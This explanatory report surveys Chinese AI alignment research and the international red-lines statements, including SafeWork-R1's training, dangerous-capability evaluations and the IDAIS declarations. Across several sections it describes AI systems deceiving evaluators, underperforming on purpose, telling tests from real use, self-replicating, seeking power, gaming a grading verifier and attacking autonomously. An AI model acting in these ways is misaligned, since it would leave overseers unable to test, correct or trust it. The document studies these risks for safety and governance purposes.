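The rights that the principles grant to AI make this harder, and privacy is only one reason. Once people regard a system as a living being with dignity and autonomy, retraining it to correct its values looks like changing somebody's character without permission. The principles allow engineers to open up and retrain today's lifeless systems, but an AI gains protection when it reaches human ability, whether or not anyone has established that it is safe. The drafters could close that gap by making the rights depend on verified good conduct as well as ability, though a conscious AI might fairly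 object that no human has to pass such a test.

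## What technical routes to alignment have Chinese laboratories proposed and tested?

Zeng Yi's group tests its ideas on small agents built for the purpose, while other Chinese laboratories start from the large language models that people already use. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. Its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced models in the six months to May 2024, up from about six a month before that. Alignment was the most popular subject. Few of the papers dealt with what happens inside the largest models, although Zeng's co-alignment plan relies on such knowledge.

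Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory have proposed a principle for the pace of safety work, classified the available techniques, trained their own model and tested other developers' models for dangerous abilities. A group at Peking University has studied whether alignment training lasts.

### The AI-45° Law

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), including the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed in *Towards AI-45° Law* that AI's safety should improve at the same rate as its capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, such progress follows a 45-degree line. They think that AI has fallen far below this line because developers add safety measures only after they find a weakness.

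The "red lines" lie in the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low. Crossing them could have catastrophic and irreversible consequences. A "yellow line" comes earlier as a warning. Models below it need only basic testing, but developers should provide much stronger assurance for any model that crosses it.

The "law" is a fairly loose recommendation. *R²AI* (2025), a later paper on the same principle, says that short departures from the diagonal are tolerable but that a long period below it raises the risk of catastrophe. The paper also argues against too much caution, because a position above the diagonal "may unnecessarily stall innovation".

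Yang and colleagues gave neither axis a unit. Capability could mean a model's average benchmark score or the length of the tasks it can finish. Safety could mean the share of harmful requests a model refuses, its chance of a serious failure, or the quality of the evidence that it won't fail. The angle depends on these choices, because rescaling either axis changes the slope of the line.

The 45-degree line would have a clear meaning if each step to the right doubled the damage a failure can do and each step up halved the chance of failure. Expected damage per task would then be constant along the line. For example, a system that fails once in 1,000 tasks and does $1,000 of damage each time does an average of $1 of damage per task. After ten doublings, a failure does about $1 million of damage, so the system can fail only about once in a million tasks to keep the same average. Even this standard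 would be too lenient for a superintelligence, because people would give it far more tasks and could not undo a permanent loss of control.

### The Causal Ladder

The same paper sorts alignment techniques into a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", which borrows from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranks questions about cause and effect on three rungs. On the lowest rung, a doctor asks whether patients who take a drug recover more often. On the second, the doctor asks what would happen if everyone took it. On the third, the doctor asks whether one particular patient would have recovered without it.

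| Layer | Pearl's rung | Purpose | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | Association | Fit the model to examples of human values | Supervised fine-tuning, machine unlearning |
| Intervenable | Intervention | Let people or other models check and correct its reasoning | Human or AI feedback, scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability |
| Reflectable | Counterfactual | Let the model examine its own choices and the alternatives | Value reflection, world models, counterfactual interpretability |

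Supervised fine-tuning means training on good sample answers, and unlearning means removing the influence of particular data. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers change parts of a network to see which ones produce a behavior. A world model lets an AI system predict the effects of its actions.

Yang and colleagues also defined five levels of trust: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. The higher levels depend more on the reflectable layer. In December 2024 they placed Llama and Qwen, two families of open models, at the first level, and OpenAI's o1 at the second because it checked policies and safety as it reasoned. A superintelligence acting on its own would need at least the fourth level.

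Karson Elmgren, writing in Logogram, doubts several of the placements. He points out that unlearning often works by fine-tuning a model to avoid unwanted behavior, which isn't very different from training on human feedback, yet the two are on different layers. Counterfactual interpretability appears as a more advanced form of mechanistic interpretability, although the term usually refers to methods for explaining more traditional machine learning. He also objects that scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability are still research goals rather than tools ready to use.

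He is right, and part of the problem is the analogy itself. Pearl's rungs rank the questions a reasoner can answer, but much of the second layer concerns what engineers do to a model. Feedback that changes a model is an intervention in that sense, but so is fine-tuning. In Pearl's scheme, data from a lower rung generally can't settle a question on a higher one. If the same held for alignment, no number of good examples could replace the ability to intervene, which would be an important result for superhuman systems. Yang and colleagues don't show that it holds, and they leave empirical tests of the framework to future work.

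### Training SafeWork-R1

Zhou wants developers to stop "making AI safe" and start "making safe AI", which *R²AI* explains as designing systems that are safe by construction. His laboratory's main attempt is a model that reasons about text and images. Its researchers built the model from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba (Shanghai AI Laboratory, *SafeWork-R1*, 2025).

The researchers first trained three other models, called verifiers, to grade the main model's answers. They trained the safety verifier on tens of thousands of answers that people had labeled. The value verifier rates answers as good or bad, based on a list of value conflicts that the researchers drew up with scholars in the humanities and social sciences. The knowledge verifier rewards correct answers that the model gives consistently and penalizes lucky guesses.

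The training had four stages:

1. **Worked examples.** The model imitates long chains of reasoning, many of them from more capable models.
2. **Several goals at once.** The researchers use reinforcement learning to improve general ability, and then train general ability, safety and values together.
3. **Shorter reasoning.** They reward the model slightly for reaching a correct answer in fewer words.
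4. **Search.** The model learns to look things up and to state how confident it is.

They chose the order within the second stage because safety tended to fade when they trained a model on harder tasks afterwards. The reward in this stage is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × use of the image + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × format + w₄ × task

The last term includes penalties for harmful answers, and the researchers kept the four weights at comparable sizes. In principle, the model can therefore offset a safety penalty by scoring higher on the other terms.

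In the third stage, the researchers sort several answers to the same general question by length and favor the shorter ones, because a reasoning model often writes unsafe things on the way to a safe answer. A correct answer normally earns about one point. It loses about 0.025 if it falls in the longer half, and answers in the shorter half gain up to about the same amount. But shorter reasoning also gives people less to inspect. In a smaller version of the model, this training made words such as "however" and "but" less frequent at moments the researchers linked to safety. They welcomed the change, although such words can also mark the point where a model corrects itself, and the reflectable layer is supposed to encourage self-correction.

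The search stage uses a constraint instead of fixed weights. The model should answer as accurately as possible while its stated confidence matches its correctness at least 90 percent of the time. After each step the algorithm updates the weight λ on this reliability:

new λ = old λ × exp(β × (0.9 − reliability))

where β sets the speed of the change. The weight grows whenever reliability is too low, so the model can't keep buying accuracy with false confidence.

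### What the scores show

The table gives the main results in percent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, average of four benchmarks | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| Harmless-looking requests that call for caution (SIUO) | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| Harmless questions answered without refusal (XSTest) | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| Completely harmless answers to hostile Chinese prompts (FLAMES) | 39.1 | 65.3 |
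| Knowledge and reasoning, average of five benchmarks | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Confident wrong answers in search tasks (lower is better) | 43 | 8 |

The model became safer without refusing more harmless questions, and it improved at mathematics and science. This is good evidence that safety training need not make a present-day model less intelligent. The model also gave fewer confident wrong answers, which may be the most useful result, since a user can work with an answer that is marked as uncertain.

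However, the model lost more than 11 points on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, though the laboratory says the drop is not significant. The test checks simple instructions, such as how long an answer should be, but being able to direct a system is part of controlling it. The model's largest gain on values was on FLAMES, which Concordia AI lists as Shanghai AI Laboratory's own benchmark. FLAMES includes Chinese values such as harmony.

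SafeWork-R1's results under deliberate attack are less convincing. Its share of harmless answers in longer conversations rose from 61 to 90 percent, but the safety verifier that scored these answers had also graded the model in training. That verifier was right 86 percent of the time on the laboratory's own test set. When the researchers read some of the conversations, they found harmful answers that it had not scored as very harmful. SafeWork-R1 may have learned partly to be safe and partly to give answers that the verifier scores well.

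The laboratory says that SafeWork-R1 achieves the AI-45° Law because safety and capability rose together. Readers can check this by plotting the model's average score on the reasoning benchmarks against its average on the safety benchmarks.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Points above the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWork-R1 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6 | 84.1 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3 | 68.7 | 19.4 |
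| Claude Opus 4 | 72.6 | 75.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.2 | 63.4 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2 | 81.6 | −2.6 |

On these figures, the original Qwen model was already almost on the diagonal, and the training then moved it at an angle of about 73 degrees. None of the six models is far below the diagonal, although Yang and colleagues had said that safety lagged far behind. The most likely explanation is that points on the two axes aren't equivalent. Including IF-Eval in the capability average would shrink the capability gain from 7.7 points to 4.5 and make the angle steeper. The graph may be a good way to argue for more safety research, but a developer can't use it to judge whether a model is safe enough.

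Elmgren's main complaint is that SafeWork-R1 doesn't obviously differ from the usual way of training advanced models, with worked examples followed by reinforcement learning, whereas attempts at safety by design normally change the architecture or seek mathematical guarantees. The complaint is fair, because the laboratory took a model that Alibaba had already built and made it safer, which in Zhou's terms is "making AI safe". Training for safety and ability together is a sensible improvement on the ordinary method rather than an alternative to it.

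The laboratory claims that the training gave the model an "intrinsic safety mindset". Its researchers measured, at each word, how much the model's internal state revealed about a safe reference answer, and found sudden peaks at words such as "remember" and "avoid". These words often introduce a warning, so a model that had only learned to write warnings would probably show peaks in the same places.

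There is little reason to expect these gains to carry over to a superhuman system. The benchmarks measure how a model responds to users and provide almost no evidence about whether it would pursue goals of its own. Human raters would have trouble judging a superhuman system's answers, and so would the verifiers. The calibration training has the same problem because it required questions with known answers.

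### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

The laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework during the 2025 World AI Conference. It uses the red and yellow lines to define three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model normally, with continued monitoring. They should add safeguards to a yellow-zone model and restrict its use, and they should suspend the development or release of a red-zone model.

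Evaluators work out what could go wrong by considering where a model runs, where the threat comes from and which ability makes the harm possible. An agent that finds software flaws is less dangerous in a sealed test environment than on the open internet with a criminal in charge. If humans lost control of a model, the threat would come from the model itself.

The framework depends on developers' willingness to use it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, and described compliance elsewhere as patchy.

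Shanghai AI Laboratory published the first results in July 2025, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It tested models for seven kinds of risk and found that none crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for strategic deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

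For a new edition, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 13 models available by 31 January 2026. Eight were Chinese, including Kimi K2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.1 and Qwen3-max. The others included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers concentrated on five of the seven risks and also tried out remedies:

- **Deception.** Training data with only 1 to 5 percent of flawed samples could make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. Reducing that share improved honesty only slightly.
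- **Manipulation.** Newer reasoning models were much better at changing opinions. Extra training made models harder to manipulate and reduced the shift in their opinions by up to 62 percent, with no loss of general ability.
- **Agents that change themselves.** Some agents collect memories and build their own tools, and can pick up unsafe habits in the process. Reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection.
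- **Cyberattacks.** Models solved easy and moderately hard exercises, but failed at those that required long planning, and they rarely recovered from a mistake.

The finding about reminders is the most relevant to superhuman AI, because it concerns systems that keep changing after their developers have tested them. A reminder in the instructions that can't keep today's agents from drifting is unlikely to restrain a more capable one. The finding about cyberattacks is now outdated, because the July break-in at Hugging Face took more persistence than Liu and colleagues had seen in their exercises.

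Such tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a failed test is weaker evidence that the model lacks it. The model may have failed because it needed better tools or because it underperformed on purpose, which Liu and colleagues also test for. Deliberate underperformance becomes a more serious concern as models improve, so a green-zone rating gives less assurance that a model lacks dangerous abilities.

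Zeng's Beijing institute has also begun this kind of testing. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for evaluating and governing frontier risks. Its authors include Feifei Zhao, Enmeng Lu and Zeng, who had all worked on the empathic agents. A second set of tests is useful because developers may tune their models to the first.

Concordia AI tracks models over time with risk indices, which rise as a model becomes riskier. In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an early report from its platform, the highest index so far had risen in a year by 50 percent for loss of control and 17 percent for chemical risks. The GPT and Claude families stayed low, while DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax spiked early in cyber risk and then declined. These differences suggest that developers' choices affect risk considerably.

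The trend was worse in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase could come from the new version of the platform launched in July. One would expect the difference reported in May if developers mostly train models to handle dangerous requests, as the laboratory did with SafeWork-R1.

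### Does alignment training last?

*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, published in 2023 by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, was at first Peking University's best-known contribution to the field. It groups the aims of alignment under robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It therefore treats controllability as part of alignment, whereas many other writers keep the two apart. Several of the same researchers then studied why a little further training so easily undoes alignment.

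In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a measure from data compression. The more closely a model fits a set of texts, the better it predicts them and the fewer bits it needs to store them. A word takes one bit if the model gives it a one in two chance, and ten bits if the model gives it a one in 1,024 chance.

A developer first trains a model on an enormous body of general text, and then aligns it with a much smaller set of examples. Ji and colleagues prove that if someone adds a small amount of new data, the model's fit to the two earlier sets worsens at very different rates. Apart from a constant factor,

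loss of fit to alignment data = k × loss of fit to general text

where k is the size of the general text divided by the size of the alignment data. If there is 10,000 times as much general text, the alignment suffers about 10,000 times as much. The authors compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further. They call the effect elasticity.

The proof assumes that the model compresses all the data together, whereas developers train on one dataset after another. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

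In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, was lower when later copies imitated earlier ones in all 27 comparisons. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the imitated text is, so it may have been lower only because the earlier copies wrote simpler answers.

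In the second, more direct experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples (safe conversations or positive film reviews), and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Models trained on more good examples did better at first, but a small number of bad examples made them fall faster and end up worse than models trained on fewer good ones. The decline then slowed. The researchers explain this pattern as a quick return towards the original model, which then resists further change.

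Ji and colleagues compared versions of Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and found that the fall was steeper in larger models. It was also steeper in copies of TinyLlama that had been trained on more general text. If the trend continued, alignment would become more fragile as models grew. But results from models with at most 7 billion parameters are a poor guide to systems more than a hundred times that size, and the researchers leave the link with scale to future work.

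"Resist" in the title of Ji and colleagues' paper does not mean that a model wants to keep its values, and the experiments provide no evidence about whether a superhuman system would. They are more relevant to recursive self-improvement, because an AI that repeatedly retrains its successors could accidentally weaken their alignment, especially if it trained them mainly for ability. Shanghai AI Laboratory saw safety fade in the same way and responded by training for it again at the end. According to Ji and colleagues, later training undoes that small final addition first. They suggest removing harmful material from the general text before training starts, but admit that this is expensive.

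Their results matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A developer can't withdraw such a model after someone removes its safeguards, and many leading Chinese models are open-weight. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published a separate framework for open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026).

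## What did Chinese scientists agree to in the 2024 red-lines consensus?

On 10 and 11 March 2024, scientists from China and abroad met in Beijing and agreed on five "red lines", things that no AI system should do or be able to do. Thirteen of the 24 signatories came from Chinese institutions, companies or government circles, among them Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi. The red lines were much firmer than the 2019 Beijing AI Principles, which had only encouraged research on the risks of superintelligence.

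### The demand for red lines at Ditchley

The Beijing meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The first took place from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. Tsinghua AIR reports that more than 20 scientists and governance experts attended and some signed a statement. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories, including Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI.

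They asked governments to define red lines and immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. They didn't say what the lines should be. They also wanted mandatory registration of powerful models, including open-source copies, and independent audits of their developers.

The Chinese text is firmer than the English. In the English version, AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but in the Chinese it "will" (将). Developers "should" satisfy regulators that their systems won't cross the lines in the English version, while in the Chinese they "must" do so to get approval. The difference may be a translator's choice, and saying that AI will pose a risk isn't the same as predicting a catastrophe. But the Chinese signatories clearly didn't soften the warning for readers in China.

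### Who met in Beijing

The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the non-profit FAR.AI, organized the Beijing meeting with BAAI. On the first day, the participants discussed technical risks and possible regulation, then agreed on the statement. On the second day, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organizers' release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), names only one of these, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. It reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

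IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories. Three were from BAAI: Huang, Zhang Hongjiang and its director, Wang Zhongyuan. Yang Yaodong, who runs an alignment laboratory at Peking University, also signed. So did four businessmen: Zhang Peng, the head of the AI developer Zhipu; Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok; Tian Tian, the head of RealAI; and the investor Tian Suning. Gao Wen, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, RealAI's chief scientist, are not on the list.

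In *AI Safety in China #13*, Concordia AI considered the signatures of Zhang Peng and Li Hang notable because neither had previously expressed major concerns about the most advanced AI. It also translated the statement's Chinese title, 北京AI安全国际共识, as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", which doesn't mention red lines as the English title does.

### The five red lines

The wording below comes from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its signatories described the list of red lines as incomplete and intended to add to it.

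| Red line | What no AI system should do | What the signatories left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | How much human help counts as "assistance" |
| Power seeking | Take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence" | "Unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | "Substantially" |
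| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | The size of the loss |
| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines | "Consistently" |

Three of the red lines concern what a system can do, so a laboratory crosses one by building a system with that ability, even if the system never misbehaves. The line on power seeking concerns how a system behaves, and the line on weapons concerns what people can do with its help. Developers can, at least in principle, finish testing a model's abilities before releasing it, but a model that never sought power in tests may still do so later.

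The ban on replication and improvement covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. To test copying, evaluators can put an agent on a computer that holds its own files and see whether a second working copy appears elsewhere. This test leaves out much of what an escaping model would have to do, such as stealing its files from a guarded data center, paying for another computer and avoiding notice. An open-weight model wouldn't have to steal its files, because they are already public. The result therefore depends heavily on what the evaluators provide. Researchers at Fudan University later claimed that existing models had crossed this red line, and critics questioned whether copying in a prepared test environment amounted to escaping human control.

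Improvement is harder to judge because people and AI systems now develop new models together. If AI does nearly all the work and a manager approves the result, the manager has given approval but hardly any assistance. A strict reading of the red line rules this out, but a laboratory could easily read it more loosely and treat the manager's approval as enough.

**Power seeking.** Almost any useful agent gains some influence. One that runs an advertising campaign wins followers for its employer, and one that manages a warehouse may need authority to place orders. A reasonable test would be whether the agent acquires money, access or permissions beyond what its task requires. This red line relies more on judgment and less on measurement than the others, because evaluators would have to decide what the task requires. An agent that rents a second computer to meet a deadline, for example, could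 be either diligent or overreaching.

**Weapons.** Researchers can compare people who have an AI model and the internet with people who have only the internet. The scientists at the 2026 London meeting, whose statement Tsinghua AIR published, cited controlled studies in which AI gave substantial help with writing virology protocols, but writing a protocol is only part of making a weapon. If one untrained person in 1,000 could design a working weapon with the internet alone, and three in 1,000 could with AI, a trial would need almost 8,000 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. No responsible researcher would run that trial, so evaluators test parts of the work and estimate the rest.

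Those estimates remain rough. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real risk, because making such weapons involves practical obstacles as well as knowledge. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This is sensible when nobody knows exactly where the line is, and it agrees with the Beijing signatories' view that developers should bear the burden of proof.

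**Cyberattacks.** Hacking skill is relatively easy to test, and Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that AI agents have reached the top 5 percent in cybersecurity competitions. The Beijing red line, however, depends on damage. The same agent might fail against a well-protected bank but shut down a hospital that runs old software, so whether it crosses the line depends partly on the victim's defenses.

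The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without human instruction, so the attack meets the red line's condition of being carried out "autonomously". Whether they crossed the line also depends on a financial threshold that nobody has set. Three months before the break-in, the scientists in London wrote mainly about criminals who use AI, and they didn't say whether any system had crossed the line their colleagues drew in Beijing.

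**Deception.** This line covers only a system that can mislead its designers or regulators about the other four dangers, so it protects the tests for those dangers. A chatbot that invents a reference or lies to a customer doesn't cross it. This is the hardest line to check, because evaluators who have been fooled find nothing wrong. Fattahi reports that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use, so the problem is not just theoretical. Researchers could train a model with a hidden ability and ask a separate team to find it. If the team failed, the researchers would know its methods were too weak, but success would be only limited reassurance about a more capable model.

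### How the signatories wanted to enforce the lines

The signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Registration would let governments see what developers in their countries were building and stop dangerous models from spreading. Each country would adopt rules that met a common standard, and any country that failed an international audit of its rules would lose access to global markets. The signatories also wanted methods for testing the red lines to be ready before there was a meaningful risk that a system would cross them.

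The threat of losing market access would give governments a reason to comply without a world authority to compel them. It would work best against small countries. The United States and China are the leading developers and also two of the largest markets, so each would have to be willing to shut out the other, at great cost to itself.

The Beijing signatories described the red lines that the Ditchley statement had left undefined, but they did not repeat its demand for immediate shutdown. Combining the two statements would give a more complete policy than either, though it might be hard to apply. Read strictly, the combined policy would require a government to shut down every copy of a model that could copy itself, including any on private computers abroad.

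Both statements include a call for developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Later in March, Zhang Hongjiang called for at least 10 or 15 percent. Concordia AI notes that this is less than the share he had signed on to, but welcomes it as a position that could be controversial for someone in industry.

### Zeng Yi's own red lines

Zeng signed the Beijing statement and then criticized it in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, a paper written with Guan and colleagues. They accept that the statement was a first step, but call its five red lines "somewhat ad hoc" because no theory explains why these five belong on the list.

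Zeng and colleagues start from a chain of events in which something triggers a failure in an AI system, the system begins to harm people, and the harm spreads until it threatens human existence. People can remove likely triggers, react quickly to a failure, or put obstacles between the failure and the catastrophe. Zeng and colleagues derive four red lines from these aims.

| Zeng and colleagues' line | IDAIS lines it is meant to include |
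|---|---|
| AI must not bypass or mislead effective human oversight | Deception, power seeking |
| AI must not help anyone target masses of people without their consent | None; this line is new |
| AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure or the environment unless human operators authorize it | Cyberattacks, and power seeking in part |
| AI must not independently research technologies that don't benefit humanity | Replication or improvement, weapons |

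The red line on infrastructure allows an AI to run a power grid within rules people have set, but not to rewrite those rules. This is clearer than a ban on "undue" power. Zeng and colleagues admit it still leaves gray areas, since an AI could gain great influence through social media without breaking any rule of the internet.

The ban on targeting masses of people covers surveillance and manipulation, so it would restrict governments as well as criminals. None of the IDAIS red lines covers how a state uses AI on its own population. Zeng and colleagues allow exceptions for actions that society has approved through democratic processes or individual consent, but say these exceptions need clarification. That clarification is important because nearly every government that watches its citizens claims to have their approval.

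The four red lines from Zeng and colleagues don't cover the five IDAIS lines as neatly as they suggest. IDAIS forbids an AI to help a terrorist design a weapon. Zeng and colleagues place this under independent research by AI, but the terrorist would be directing the research. Their ban on targeting masses of people would cover it better. Copying also fits poorly under independent research, since a program that copies itself to a rented server isn't doing research. The oversight line might apply if the program acted secretly, and limits on infrastructure might stop it from growing. The IDAIS line names copying directly, which is more useful to an engineer who has to write a test.

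The phrase "non-humanity-beneficial technologies" is vaguer than anything in the Beijing statement. Much basic research has no clear benefit when it begins. Zeng and colleagues explain the purpose of red lines better than IDAIS does, but their list is weaker.

Zeng hopes for symbiosis, which he and his co-authors describe as a goal that rests on trust in advanced AI. Empathy and shared values are supposed to make an AI behave well when it works properly. Red lines, which rest on a presumption of distrust, complement that goal because they are meant to prevent a catastrophe if the AI's inner morality fails.

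### What the later meetings added

The third meeting took place in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes its purpose as finding ways to enforce the Beijing lines. The result was IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which has three proposals:

- **Emergency preparedness.** National safety authorities would register models, report incidents to one another and prepare plans for a catastrophe. An international body would bring them together.
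- **Safety assurance.** Early-warning thresholds would mark the abilities at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. The developer of a model above such a threshold would need a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community. Monitoring would continue after release.
- **Verification.** Researchers would develop ways for states to check claims by developers and by other states, through audits, software records and perhaps mechanisms built into AI chips.

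The Venice signatories also wrote more candidly about the limits of testing, which they said gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and can't guarantee the safety of advanced systems. Early-warning thresholds are a reasonable response to vague red lines, because a developer who doesn't know exactly where a red line is can still stop well before it. Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow lines, which Zhou Bowen had presented two months before Venice, follow the same reasoning. Two of his co-authors on the AI-45° Law, Yang Chao and Lu Chaochao, signed the Venice statement.

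Verification matters because the American and Chinese governments have little reason to trust each other's claims. The scientists asked states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities. That separation is hard to maintain, because a test that shows whether a model can attack a power grid also shows a rival how capable the model is. Futurism complained that the Venice statement is relatively vague about what the risks are and how they might arise. This is a fair description of the text on its own, but its signatories referred readers to the Beijing red lines.

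At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, the participants focused on AI that deceives people and escapes their control. The signatories wrote that some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", whereas earlier statements had placed most of this danger in the future. They asked for compulsory safety evaluations, research on systems that are safe by design, and global red lines that an international body could help verify.

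Concordia AI's *Special Edition* calls these "behavioral" red lines, and the organizers describe them as actions that AI must never take. Most of the earlier Beijing lines concerned what AI systems were able to do. Inspectors can more easily agree on whether a system did something than on whether it could have. But a ban on behavior may give no warning until the behavior occurs, which is too late if the behavior is an escape.

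The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were again among the signatories, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The declaration addressed criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups that use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The signatories expected such groups to gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year.

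The London statement called on governments and developers to agree on thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delay in release, and to put these into a legal compact "rather than voluntary commitments alone". It did not use the term "red line". It also called for identity checks on users of the most dangerous models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. It mentioned loss of control only briefly, as one of the broader risks ahead. It is the most practical of the five statements but offers the least on superintelligence.

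### Which Chinese names came and went

The table gives the main Chinese signatories of the first four statements, from IDAIS's lists and the organizers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

| Signatory | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
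| Zhang Hongjiang (BAAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Xue Lan | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fu Ying | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Huang Tiejun (BAAI) | – | Yes | – | – |
| Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI) | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Li Hang (ByteDance) | – | Yes | – | – |
| Zhang Peng (Zhipu) | – | Yes | – | – |
| Tang Jie (Zhipu) | – | – | Yes | – |
| Tian Tian (RealAI) | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Lu Chaochao (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | – | – | Yes | Yes |

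A missing name may mean only that the person didn't travel, but the institutions involved did change with the host. BAAI, the local partner in Beijing, had nobody on the Shanghai list. The partners in Shanghai were Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Zhou Bowen attended in Shanghai but is not listed as a signatory.

The Shanghai newcomers included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company Stepfun, and Pan Xudong of Fudan University. Two more, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that advises on policy and helps write technical standards. Their signatures may matter more than a famous professor's, because their employer can turn a red line into a test that companies must take.

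### What the signatures achieved

None of these statements binds anyone. Concordia AI pointed out at the time that the Beijing statement did not commit Zhipu or ByteDance to any concrete safety measure. Employees of both companies signed the text, which asks governments to regulate AI and developers to prove their systems safe. No government was a party, so states made no commitments either.

The organizers' case for these meetings rests on access and influence. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) argued that such meetings are a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Heide went on to run the Safe AI Forum, so this is an organizer's hope from the start of the series, not an independent finding about its results. The scientists did, however, take their statements directly to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai. According to Concordia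 AI, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton also met Shanghai's party secretary, a Politburo member, in July 2025.

The influence of the consensus is harder to establish. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, cites both the Ditchley and Beijing statements. Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework covers self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and deception, which is most of the Beijing list. But researchers elsewhere were worried about the same dangers, so the laboratory might have chosen them anyway. Zhang Peng's company Zhipu, now called Z.AI, published its framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI more than two and a half years after he signed in Beijing, but nothing shows that his signature led to it.

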